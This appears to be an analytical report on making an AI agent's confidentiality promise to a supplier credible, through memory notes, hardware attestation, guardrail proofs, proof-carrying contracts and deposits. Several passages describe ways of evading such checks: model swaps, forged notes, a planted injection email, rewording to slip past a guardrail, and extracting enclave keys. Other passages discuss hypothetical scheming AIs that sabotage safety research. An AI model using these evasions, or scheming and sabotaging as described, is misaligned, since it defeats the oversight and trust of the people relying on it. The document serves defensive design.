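A note works only if the model's weights dispose it to honour the note, so the same note can protect the supplier more or less after the manufacturer changes models. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B belong to the same family, yet they made opposite errors with the same promises. After a model change, the supplier needs new evidence that the agent will follow the note.

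The note's dependence on the weights could also reduce the number of tests needed. By the earlier calculation, a supplier needs about 28,400 clean tests to keep the chance of a breach in 1,000 occasions below 10%. If 100 suppliers each relied on a separately trained promise, testers would need 2.84 million. If all of them relied on one model's disposition to follow notes, one set of 28,400 might be enough. Testers could invent contracts with different parties, dates and exceptions, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes with the text. They could begin before any real contract existed, and a new contract would not require new training.

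The saving is real only if the disposition is general. In Shin's experiments, average compliance ranged from 0% for reading files individually to 97% for recording the reasons for decisions. In Chen's experiments, compaction raised violations by 62 percentage points for the rule against outside email and not at all for the rule against disclosing a customer's social security number. A good average could therefore hide poor results for the kind of contract the supplier has. If testers spread 28,400 tests evenly over 100 kinds of contract, each kind would get only 284, far too few on their own for 1,000 occasions.

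When many firms rely on the same model's disposition to follow notes, a message that persuades it to ignore one note may work against all of them. A model that faithfully follows notes will also follow forged ones. Promises trained separately would be less likely to fail together, but training a model for each contract is impractical. The realistic alternative is a general habit of discretion, which testers would also have to check across many situations.

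The general disposition seems easier to verify if the tests cover many kinds of contract and report each separately. Similar results across 20 kinds would give the supplier some reason to expect the same for its own kind of contract, though it should still test that kind most heavily. A trained habit of discretion would be a useful backup if the note goes missing. In Chen's experiments, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, but by only 6 for safety rules that models often follow without being told.

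The supplier can find out whether the note or a habit of discretion is protecting its prices by sending the same staged enquiries to three copies of the agent. One copy has the note, one has no note, and one has a note saying that the supplier has waived the promise and made the prices public. If only the first copy withholds the prices, the agent is following the note and could disclose them if the note were lost. If all three withhold the prices, the agent has a habit of discretion, but the test gives no evidence that it reads the terms.

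## Proving which model and memory are running

The supplier can test a copy of the manufacturer's agent, have an auditor read its weights and countersign the note in its memory, and still be dealing with a different system in March. Swapping the model removes a commitment held in the weights, starting the agent without the note removes one held in memory, and a new line in the instructions can override either.

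Outsiders can't easily tell when an agent's model has been swapped. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) secretly replaced the model behind a simulated registrar's agent with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Without a defence, nothing stopped the swap in any trial, because the substitute did the job. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) cite real cases of developers impersonating their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

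Let h be the probability that the system the supplier examined is the one that runs for the full twelve months. Write k₁ for the probability that the examined system keeps the promise, and k₀ for the probability that a replacement would. Then

k = hk₁ + (1 − h)k₀.

If k₁ is 0.95, k₀ is 0.3 and h is 0.7, k is about 0.76, and the supplier should not disclose its prices. For k to reach 0.9, h has to be at least about 0.92.

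Attestation, a hardware-backed proof of what is loaded on a machine, can raise h because it identifies the holder of the promise. It doesn't change k₁, because it doesn't show whether the holder will keep the promise. If k₁ is 0.85, then even with perfect attestation the supplier's probability that the promise will be kept is 0.85. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of such hardware, that a model with a backdoor planted before measurement will pass attestation and then run as the attacker intended.

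### How attestation works

Whoever controls a computer's operating system can ordinarily read or change anything in its memory. Attestation relies on a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that the chip isolates even from the operating system. The supplier would check the manufacturer's agent in four steps.

1. The chip sets aside the protected area and encrypts it with keys that the operating system never has.
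2. As software loads into the area, the chip computes a hash of it, known as the measurement.
3. The supplier sends a new random number. The hardware puts this number and the measurement into a report and signs it with a protected key. A chain of certificates links the key to the chipmaker or cloud company.
4. The supplier checks the signature and the certificates, confirms that the random number is its own, and compares the measurement with the value that the parties agreed on.

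The software can add its own data to the report, such as a hash of a message and the reply. This ties the reply to the measured software.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protected area has to include them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on recent hardware. The main processor and the GPU each produce a report, the link between them is encrypted, and the GPU releases its keys only after the reports pass their checks. This protection slows processing only slightly. Forough and colleagues cite tests of NVIDIA's earlier H100 in which it reduced throughput by 4% to 8%.

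### What the report has to cover

A matching measurement shows only that the software is the version the parties agreed on, so someone must examine that version beforehand. The measurement also covers only what the software's designers chose to measure.

| Item | What could go wrong if the report leaves it out | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, including any adapter | The manufacturer runs a model that nobody tested | Hash the files as they load |
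| Instructions | A new line tells the agent to share prices | Hash the full text |
| Memory-loading code | The code skips the note | Measure it with the other software at launch |
| Current record | Genuine code loads a memory from before the promise | Put the record's hash and the latest log root in each report |
| Tools | The email tool attaches the price list to every message | Measure each tool's code, and require a separate report from any tool that runs elsewhere |

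Weights, code and tools rarely change, so the parties can agree on their hashes in advance. Memory changes with every conversation, so a hash agreed in advance would soon be out of date. The parties can instead agree on loading code that checks the memory for the countersigned record, runs the model only if the record is there, and adds the record's hash to each report. The supplier then relies on code it has already approved to check a memory it cannot see.

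The manufacturer would probably have to build this itself, because Forough and colleagues found that no confidential computing framework now in use protects long-term memory stores. The contract would also need a procedure for updates, since even a harmless bug fix changes the measurement. An auditor could repeat the tests on the new version, and both firms would then sign its hash.

### Proof that a safeguard ran

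A manufacturer that won't show its instructions even to an auditor could still prove something narrower, that a reply passed through a particular guardrail. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can do this while keeping the agent private. The guardrail is open-source software that checks an agent's messages and actions. For the supplier, it might block any email that contains a figure from the price list.

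A wrapper program contains the guardrail and handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The enclave measures the wrapper at launch but not the agent, which the developer loads afterward. For each reply, the enclave signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the reply. The user computes the expected measurement from the published code and compares it with the one in the report. A valid report shows that this wrapper, with this guardrail, produced this reply to this message.

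Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. To test it, they altered a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the reply in another 100. Verification caught every change. Guardrail checks and replies took 25% to 38% longer inside the enclave, producing a report added about a tenth of a second, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The overall delay averaged 34%. The server cost $0.192 an hour, or under $1,700 a year. That is 18.5 times as much as an ordinary server that could run the agent, but affordable for an order on which the supplier alone would make 10,000.

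The proof doesn't show that the guardrail works. Llama Guard 3, one of the two guardrails in the experiments, caught only 54% of unsafe content. Suppose the supplier thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the agent will try to leak the prices, and that it would try only once. A guardrail that stops 54% of attempts cuts the chance of a leak to 0.18, which raises k from 0.6 to 0.82. To raise k to 0.9, it would have to stop 75% of attempts, and more if the agent tries repeatedly.

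A dishonest manufacturer can search privately for wording that gets past the guardrail, because the guardrail's code is public. For example, it could write prices as percentages of the competitor's prices. The unmeasured agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper to run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text, such as instructions, and not executable code. They also warn against advertising the proof as a proof of safety.

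The model itself also ran outside the enclave. The agent called GPT-5.1 through an external interface, so the report said nothing about the weights.

### When the model runs on another company's servers

Many manufacturers will use a commercial model by sending each request to the model company over the internet. The supplier can't expect that company to change its servers for one contract, so Grigor and colleagues authenticate the exchange between the agent and the company instead of the computation.

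One scheme begins with an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's model and tools and how to verify each one. The document's hash is the agent's identifier. The scheme uses Web Proofs to verify calls to the model. The agent's host can set up its encrypted connection to the model company only with the help of an independent server called a notary, which cannot read what passes over the connection. The notary signs a cryptographic commitment to the exchange, and the host can later reveal chosen parts while hiding passwords and private instructions.

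A first message took 15% to 80% longer with a Web Proof than without one, and the delay grows as the conversation gets longer because each request repeats the earlier messages. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a direct call took 1.8 seconds, a first message with a proof took 2.5 seconds, and the 32nd message with a proof took 6.6 seconds. Relaying messages through an enclave added at most about 20%, but the enclave handles the text unencrypted, so a flaw in the enclave could expose the messages. Either delay is tolerable for an agent that answers email.

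A valid Web Proof shows that the model company's server returned a particular reply to a particular request. The supplier still has to trust the company to run the model it names, and an unannounced update under the same name would not invalidate the proof. Grigor and colleagues also acknowledge that a host can reuse old proofs and choose which outputs to reveal. That is a serious weakness for a promise of silence, since the manufacturer could prove eleven refusals and omit a twelfth reply that disclosed the prices.

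An agent that runs its own model can offer more evidence. Forough and colleagues describe Omega, a platform that measures agents, base models, adapters and tools before any of them can influence the work. An agent's messages carry a cryptographic commitment to its full software configuration, so another firm's agent can check which system it is dealing with. This is close to what the supplier needs to identify the holder of the commitment. Delegation makes this harder, because if the manufacturer's agent passes an enquiry to a second agent, which passes it to a third, the supplier needs evidence about all three. Forough and colleagues found no current hardware that natively combines attestation reports along such a chain.

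Nguyen and Husain's design doesn't need special hardware. An organisation signs the approved model, tool list and hash of instructions for each of its agents. When an agent contacts another organisation, it sends a report of what it is running, and the receiver compares the report with the signed values. In simulation, checks of this kind raised the share of model swaps stopped from 0% to 100%, and the share of altered instructions stopped from 27% to 100%.

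These perfect scores follow almost directly from the design, because the simulated measurements were truthful and the check only compares values. The supplier would get its measurements from the manufacturer's server, so they would be little more reliable than the manufacturer's claims. The simulation also checked an agent only once, when a request entered the group of organisations, and did not check the agents the request reached later.

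### Between the check and the act

A measurement at launch shows what was loaded, but an agent's behaviour can change afterwards without any change to the measured files, for example if it reads a web page with planted instructions. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls verification at a single point in time inherently incomplete for AI agents, partly because the same input can produce different outputs.

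The manufacturer could also swap systems between checks. If it runs a different one for a fraction f of the time, n checks at random moments catch it with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose the swap lasts four hours a month. One random check a day would catch it in about 15% of months, and the supplier would need about 14 checks a day to catch it in 90% of months. Attaching a report to every reply, as Jin and colleagues' system does, removes the need for random checks, but only for replies that have a report.

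Another approach is to monitor what the agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents on scientific computing clusters. It records each agent's requests to the operating system and compares them with declared limits on which files the agent may open, which addresses it may contact and how much data it may send. With checks every second, the system detected all four kinds of attack that the researchers built, typically in under a second. But the method depends on the checker controlling the cluster. The manufacturer could use it to guard its own agent against outsiders, but the supplier could not use it to check that agent because it doesn't control the manufacturer's machines.

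Attestation can also succeed on an agent whose memory is out of date. Forough and colleagues warn that an operator may restore an enclave to an earlier snapshot, which leaves it with genuine software but an old state. If the code that loads the memory requires the supplier's record, it would reject a memory from before the promise but accept one from before a later amendment, such as an addition to the list of competitors. To prevent this, the code could fetch the latest log root from an outside witness before each reply, and the supplier could confirm through attestation that it does.

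Parallel copies are a more basic problem. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone with a model's weights can copy them and that one agent configuration may run as thousands of instances at once. Attestation can prove that a particular system is running on one machine, but it can't rule out other systems running elsewhere. The manufacturer could use an attested agent to deal with the supplier and an ordinary copy, with the same files, to answer competitors.

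The supplier can control which copy of the agent receives the prices, even though it can't count the copies. The attested agent would create a pair of encryption keys inside the enclave and include the public key in its report. After checking the report, the supplier would encrypt the price list with that key. Only the attested agent could then read the list, so an ordinary copy would have nothing to disclose. This protection lasts only while the prices stay inside the enclave, and the manufacturer's staff will need to see some of them to approve an order.

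### Attacks on the hardware

All of this assumes that nobody can extract the chip's secrets. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a small device inserted between a memory module and its slot. Both exploit the fact that current server chips always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same text. In TEE.fail, an attacker who watches the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. Fixing this requires new hardware.

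*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that the TEE.fail attack takes about three minutes and defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, and a manufacturer that runs the agent on its own server has both. SC Media reports that the attack uses cheap off-the-shelf electronics and can extract attestation keys, and that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix. With such a key, the manufacturer could sign a report for the agreed software while running different software. The attack could easily be worthwhile if a competitor would pay 20,000 for the prices, as in the earlier example.

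Designs for attesting AI models often treat physical attacks as out of scope, including *PAL*M* (2026), which attests properties of large generative models. Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan generation of server chips.

The supplier should therefore ask for the agent to run in a large cloud company's data centre, where the manufacturer can't open the machines. *TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded sites resist these physical attacks better. The supplier would then depend on the cloud company's guards and staff, who have less to gain from the supplier's price list than the manufacturer does. The supplier should also list the chips it accepts and remove any that researchers break.

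### When neither side trusts the other's chips

Rival governments might not accept any chip that the other side could have tampered with. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way for them to check each other's use of AI without relying on such a chip.

Simple devices on a data centre's network cables hash all the traffic. Only the hashes leave the building, and the operator keeps the traffic. Later, the checker picks some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data inside a sealed room. Computers belonging to each side, and ideally to a third party, independently repeat the model's work and compare the results with the record. Nothing leaves the room except a verdict, which the computers release only if they agree.

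The results can match exactly only if the operator records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. The scheme also depends on guards and inspections to prevent the operator from running a cable around the monitoring devices.

Building all this for one price list wouldn't be worthwhile, but an independent auditor could re-run a random sample of the agent's messages on its own computers. Suppose the agent sends 10,000 messages in a year and the auditor re-runs 300. If a different model wrote 1% of the messages, the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the different model wrote only one message, the chance is 3%. Sampling is therefore likely to detect a lasting swap but miss a single leak.

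A small chance of detection can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. Cankaya notes that cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. With a 3% chance of detection and an expected gain of 20,000, the penalty would have to exceed about 670,000.

The manufacturer could give a zero-knowledge proof that a model with committed weights produced a reply, instead of re-running the work. Cankaya bases cost estimates on zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. A newer system by Liang and colleagues, which proves how a model scores on a text, took 131 seconds for a model of that size, plus the time for commitments. The two measurements may not be directly comparable.

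At those speeds, proving 1,000 replies, one pass each, would take one GPU between a day and a half and nine days. That would be practical for a year's contract between a supplier and a manufacturer. Cankaya estimates from zkLLM's results that proving the same replies from a model 100 times the size would take ten times as long, or about three months of GPU time.

These proofs use whole numbers, while the models normally calculate with rounded decimals, so the version in the proof differs very slightly from the one that wrote the reply. Nobody has yet shown how to reproduce the exact rounding efficiently inside a proof. Only someone with the weights can produce the proof, so for a commercial model the manufacturer would need the model company's help. The supplier couldn't check a reply that nobody recorded, so it would also need a complete list of the messages that left the manufacturer, perhaps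 from the manufacturer's email provider.

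## Enforcing the agreement outside the AI

The supplier can use attestation to identify which agent holds its prices, but it still has to judge whether that agent will keep them confidential. The supplier could avoid this judgement by making a leak impossible, or so expensive that the manufacturer would take care to prevent one. This is external enforcement, in which a mechanism outside the AI blocks actions that would break the agreement or withholds payment if they occur.

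Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, argue against relying on the AI's disposition at all. People can cooperate without knowing one another's intentions because contracts and courts give them a reason to keep their word. But the law does not generally hold an AI agent liable for a breach, and even if it did, the agent might not care. Compensation also cannot undo every harm, such as the leak of a confidential price list. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore want to prevent breaches rather than rely on compensation afterward.

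### A proof with every action

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract's clauses, which must hold at every moment, let the agent commit at most 2,000 euros, send the family's passport only to one consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The contract's goal is three confirmed nights and a visa. The agency's payment of 300 euros is held in escrow, so neither side can touch it until the contract ends. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

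The agent runs inside the Airlock, a program that holds the passport and the escrow money and carries out every action for the agent. Both sides use attestation to confirm that the Airlock is running its published software. With each action it requests, the agent must supply a proof that the action cannot break a clause. The proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is valid. Otherwise, the agent gets an error message.

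The agent in the example serves the agency better than it serves the family. It tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but it cannot prove that the hotel meets the rating clause because nobody has rated it. The contract leaves ratings to an "expert", an AI model with a fixed prompt, which rates the Belvedere 5. When the agent asks again, it gets the same recorded answer. It then books the Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros. Later, the agent receives a planted email with instructions to send the passport to a false address, and the Airlock blocks the attempt because the address isn't the consulate's. The agent also tries to collect the 300 euros too early and fails. Once it has the bookings and the visa, it proves that it has met the goal, and the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family.

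To define what a proof must show, let C be the clauses and v the part of the situation that the agent can see. Each tool comes with a model D of its possible effects. D(i, s, s′) holds if using the tool with input i in situation s could lead, at any point during the action, to situation s′. For every situation s that satisfies C and looks like v to the agent, the proof must establish that

at least one s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and every such s′ satisfies C.

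The first half excludes actions that the model does not cover, and the second makes the agent allow for the worst case. For example, after the agent has committed 900 euros, it cannot book a room that could cost 1,200, even if the hotel would probably charge less, because the total could reach 2,100.

The situation may change while the agent is working on a proof, for example if a hotel cancels a room, so the proof must still hold after a stated number of the Airlock's routine checks. If a check shows that waiting longer could break a clause, the Airlock intervenes. By default, it ends the contract.

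Under a proof-carrying contract, the parties state what must remain true, and the agent has to prove that each action keeps it true. A list of permitted actions would be simpler, but its author would have to foresee every situation in which a permitted action could do harm. Proofs may be hard to find, but the agent can get help from any theorem-proving system, since proofs are easy to check and the check will reject a wrong one.

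### The guarantees and their assumptions

Ciliberto and colleagues prove two main guarantees. The first, commitment, is that every clause holds from the contract's start until it closes, even if the agent is hostile and whatever it requests. The second, completion, is that the contract can end in only three ways. It is void if the conditions for starting it never held, settled if the agent proved that the goal was met, and terminated if a condition for ending it arose, such as a refused visa. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. Neither guarantee ensures that the agent does the work or that a bank completes the payment.

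The guarantees rest on seven assumptions, and none concerns the agent's intentions.

| What has to be true | How it could fail for the supplier |
|---|---|
| The clauses protect what the parties want to protect | They cover the price list but not the hint that a bid of 92 would win |
| The models include everything the tools can do | The email tool also copies each message to an outside archive |
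| The Airlock's records match the world | An approved recipient has left to work for a competitor |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has its own internet connection |
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| The Airlock's own routines start and keep the contract within its clauses | A routine backup stores the list on an open server |
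| The Airlock runs as designed | The manufacturer extracts a chip's secret key, fakes the attestation and runs altered software |

Suppose the supplier gives an unrestrained agent a 0.6 chance of keeping the promise, and the seven assumptions a probability c of all being true. If they are true the prices are safe, and if not the supplier is back at 0.6, so

k = c + 0.6(1 − c).

This reaches the supplier's threshold of 0.9 when c is 0.75, which requires a probability of about 0.96 for each assumption, given the ones before it. The supplier can reach the threshold without learning anything about the agent's character. But if there is also a 5% chance that an employee leaks the prices in some other way, c has to be about 0.87, and each assumption needs a probability of just over 0.98.

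The first assumption is the hardest to check, because no proof can show that the parties asked for the right thing. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. They suggest using other AI systems to draft clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for outcomes that satisfy the contract but that the client would find unacceptable. They leave measuring how well this would help, and how often agents could find their proofs in time, to future work.

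### What the Airlock can keep secret

The supplier could send its encrypted price list to an Airlock that both firms have checked. Under the main clause, the Airlock would send the list only to the supplier and certain purchasing staff until 10 December 2027. Only a message signed by the supplier could add a recipient.

Ciliberto and colleagues define a sending tool that suits this clause. Sent is the set of document–recipient pairs that the agent has disclosed so far, and Allowed is the set that the contract permits. The clause requires Sent to stay within Allowed, so to send document d to recipient r, the agent has to prove only that (d, r) is in Allowed. In their model, partial and failed deliveries count as disclosures, since a recipient may have read half the list before the connection broke.

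The tool blocks an agent that tries to attach the price list to an email to a competitor. Hints are harder to block, and how well the Airlock can block them depends on whether the agent may read the list. In the travel example, the agent never sees the passport's contents, so it cannot describe them to anyone. But a purchasing agent has to compare prices. The Airlock could answer the agent's questions without showing it the list, but the answers would reveal information too. If a price is one of 128 possible values, seven yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it.

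A stricter arrangement lets the agent read the list but write only to the approved recipients. This blocks any hint the agent might send directly to a competitor, however it is worded, because the clause restricts messages by address alone. The manufacturer would then need a second agent, with no access to the list, to deal with other sellers, and would have to keep the first agent's notes from reaching the second. Ciliberto and colleagues have so far worked out their scheme for one agent under one contract.

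If a single agent has to read the prices and also write to competitors, something must judge the content of its messages. The contract could appoint an AI model as the expert that decides whether a message contains a hint, but the clause would then be only as reliable as that model. If the expert misses 5% of hints, each miss is independent, and the agent tries 20 wordings, at least one hint gets through 64% of the time. The contract should therefore also limit the number of attempts. *Alignment Contracts*, another 2026 scheme, by Ciliberto and colleagues, reports a similar limitation. It proves which recorded events a monitor will permit, but offers only heuristic defences against attacks hidden in the content of permitted messages.

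The Airlock also cannot take back information that has already left it. If the supplier emailed the list to the manufacturer in October and signed the contract in December, copies may remain in a mailbox, in the agent's ordinary memory and on a colleague's laptop. Information also leaves if the agent's model runs on another company's servers, because that company receives everything the agent reads, even if the Airlock checks every action. The supplier would have to accept that company as a recipient or insist that the model run inside protected hardware.

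A promise to act in good faith is even harder to enforce. Suppose the manufacturer's agent asks for the prices with no intention of ordering, and its staff use them to decide how hard to press their current vendor. The agent has sent the list only to approved people, and the Airlock's records look the same as if it had considered the offer honestly and turned it down. Only the agent's reason for asking is different, and no clause about recipients or spending can capture that. An expert could try to judge the agent's reasons, but Ciliberto and colleagues warn that the way a party presents evidence may sway an expert's verdict.

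### Making a leak expensive

When the Airlock cannot prevent a breach, the supplier can arrange for the manufacturer to pay for it afterwards. The manufacturer might place a deposit in escrow for the twelve months and lose it if a neutral judge finds that it leaked the prices. Let d be the probability that the judge would detect a leak and trace it to the manufacturer. To deter a leak, the deposit times d has to exceed the gain from cheating, as with the penalty for secretly swapping models. If a competitor would pay 20,000 for the prices and d is 0.3, the deposit has to exceed about 67,000. The supplier can raise d by giving each customer a slightly different list, so that a leaked copy can be traced, though this would not help if the manufacturer only hinted at the prices.

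If the supplier receives the forfeited deposit, it also has less to lose. With a deposit of 90,000 and d at 0.3, it recovers 27,000 on average after a leak. This reduces its expected loss from 90,000 to 63,000, and the probability it needs before sharing its prices falls from 0.9 to 0.86. But the supplier would then profit from a false accusation, so the judge has to be independent.

The supplier could not rely instead on a year-end rebate, paid only if the prices have not leaked, even if any leak were certain to be detected. It expects to make 10,000 on the order and could not sensibly offer a rebate larger than that, while a competitor would pay 20,000 for the prices.

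Reputation can replace part of the deposit. If the manufacturer would lose 40,000 in future business when news of a leak spread, a deposit of about 27,000 is enough when d is 0.3. The reputation has to belong to the company, because the company can replace its agent with a new one that has no history. The news also has to reach other suppliers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that meet under rules several organisations have agreed on from agents that meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. A trading platform with agreed rules could hold deposits, publish rulings and exclude firms that leak. On the open internet, the supplier would have to arrange all of this itself.

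Legal liability adds the threat of a lawsuit, and the countersigned record shows whom to sue. For agents with no obvious owner, the legal article *How to Count AIs* proposes an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, which could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The supplier would then have a company with assets to sue and a human owner to trace.

All these penalties fall on the manufacturer. They give it a reason to choose a careful agent and guard it well, but they don't deter an agent that leaks by mistake or for its own purposes.

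### Paying the AI to comply

Some researchers have considered bargaining with the AI itself, even if its goals conflict with its developer's. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that secretly sabotages safety research but is too weak to have much chance of taking power. The developer offers to donate money to a foundation that will use it to further the AI's interests, within limits. In return, the AI stops the sabotage and helps in other ways, such as pointing out security flaws.

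An engineer can check a reported security flaw the same day, but it's much harder to tell whether the AI has stopped holding back its best research ideas. Stastny and colleagues therefore propose keeping most of the money in escrow until investigators have far better tools for identifying the AI's motives and can judge whether it kept the bargain. This works only if the developer preserves the AI's weights and records, and if the AI is willing to wait for its reward.

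Nardo (2025) describes a similar plan in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*. Since an AI cannot sign a contract, the company would sign one with particular people, who would promise to compensate the AI later. A commenter, eggsyntax, suggested that an escrow agent hold the money while those people only judge compliance, so that they are not tempted to keep it. Nardo measures the AI's incentive as how much more it can expect to gain from its best way of complying than from its best way of not complying. The reward therefore adds to the incentive only to the extent that the AI believes it will arrive. Another commenter objected that a sufficiently advanced AI would always gain more by breaking the deal, and Nardo replied that the plan is for weaker systems.

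The supplier can use delayed adjudication by requiring the manufacturer to keep signed logs and copies of the agent for five years. If the manufacturer expects investigators to get better at reading these records, it will also expect a higher chance of eventually being caught for a breach today. Raising that chance, d, from 0.3 to 0.6 would halve the necessary deposit, to about 33,000.

A deal also requires an AI whose agreement in one conversation governs what it does in others. The developer might achieve this by adding a summary of the deal to later prompts or by training the AI on documents about it. Redwood Research favours training, but lists several ways in which an apparent deal could still be empty. The AI might not believe, in a new context, that it ever agreed. It might have had no sabotage to give up and have accepted for no particular reason. Or it might scheme only in some contexts,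 and have agreed in one where it doesn't. Nardo agreed with a commenter that a promise lasting several years seems to need an agent with a continuing identity, and that current AIs are nothing like that.

Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, requires less. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Pan says the only prerequisite is that AIs "act like they're able to make deals". The article describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do, and offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice if it objected. Claude accepted over 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. Claude could respond to an offer, but the payment may not have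 been the reason it did.

If an AI can do its whole part of a deal in one conversation, such as by revealing a security flaw, it is enough for the AI to act like a party to the deal. The supplier, however, needs every copy of the agent that can access the prices to keep them secret for twelve months. An agreement with one copy is of little use to the supplier unless the other copies also receive the terms, and a note in shared memory would pass them on more simply than a payment would.

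The legal article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which its authors discuss in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, proposes letting highly capable AI systems make contracts in their own right, hold property and bring certain claims in court, mainly to reduce the risk of catastrophe. An AI that owned property and cared about keeping it would have something to lose by breaking its word.

### Constrained or committed

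*Proof-Carrying Contracts* is subtitled "Commitments AI Agents Cannot Break". It is debatable whether an agent has made a commitment if it cannot break the terms.

On one view, a contract needs only reliable performance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes Thomas Hobbes, who thought that words alone are too weak to restrain ambition and greed, and that an agreement based on mutual trust becomes void on any reasonable suspicion unless some power can compel both sides to perform. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* likewise treats the ability to commit as valuable for its effects. Where nobody can enforce agreements, rivals waste resources on arms races and miss profitable trades, whatever their intentions. Similarly, the supplier makes the same 10,000 whether the agent's discretion or the Airlock's software kept its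 prices safe.

On the opposing view, a promise needs somebody who could break it and who is moved by having given it. A safe with a time lock stays shut until morning, but it has made no promise. The philosopher Joseph Raz writes that promises close off options "normatively speaking". If you promise a friend a lift home, you can still drive off alone, but you would wrong your friend. The Airlock closes the option physically and leaves nobody with a duty.

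Other philosophers explain what the safe's owner would be missing. H. L. A. Hart held that a promise gives its recipient temporary authority over what the promisor does. David Owens argues that people often want this authority for its own sake, apart from any wish to predict what will happen. Seana Shiffrin argues that promises bind because of something in the relationship between the two parties. T. M. Scanlon holds that to promise is to assure someone that you will do something. Passi (2023), in *Promising by Normative Assurance*, replies that the assurance is about the normative situation. In a case like the supplier's, this would mean assuring the supplier that the promisor now owes it silence. An Airlock can provide much of the assurance that Scanlon describes, but none of the assurance that Passi describes.

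These arguments show that an agent doesn't make a promise merely by running inside an Airlock, but the manufacturer has still made one. It signed the record, owes the supplier confidentiality and can break its word through its staff.

The ability to break a promise also doesn't seem essential to having made it. Someone who promises not to drive home from a party, and then hands over the car keys, has still promised. The question is whether the promise would have had any effect if they had kept the keys. For an AI agent, the earlier comparison of copies with and without the note would help answer this if it were run outside the Airlock. A difference between the copies would show that the agent responds to the promise, but not that it understands the promise as a duty.

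The distinction matters most to the supplier in situations the contract doesn't cover. As Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that pursues its own ends within the clauses will exploit them most where they fall short of what the parties meant. An agent motivated by the promise itself might withhold a hint that nobody had thought to prohibit, or tell the supplier that an employee had copied the prices.

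The supplier can learn little about whether an agent wants to leak its prices from the agent's good conduct inside the Airlock. If the Airlock works, an agent that wants to leak them and one that doesn't will both finish the year without a leak, so a clean record has a likelihood ratio of 1. Their failed attempts might differ, but the Airlock that Ciliberto and colleagues describe logs only the requests it accepts. The supplier should ask for a log of rejected requests too, because an agent that repeatedly tried to write to a competitor shouldn't be trusted with a price list outside the Airlock.
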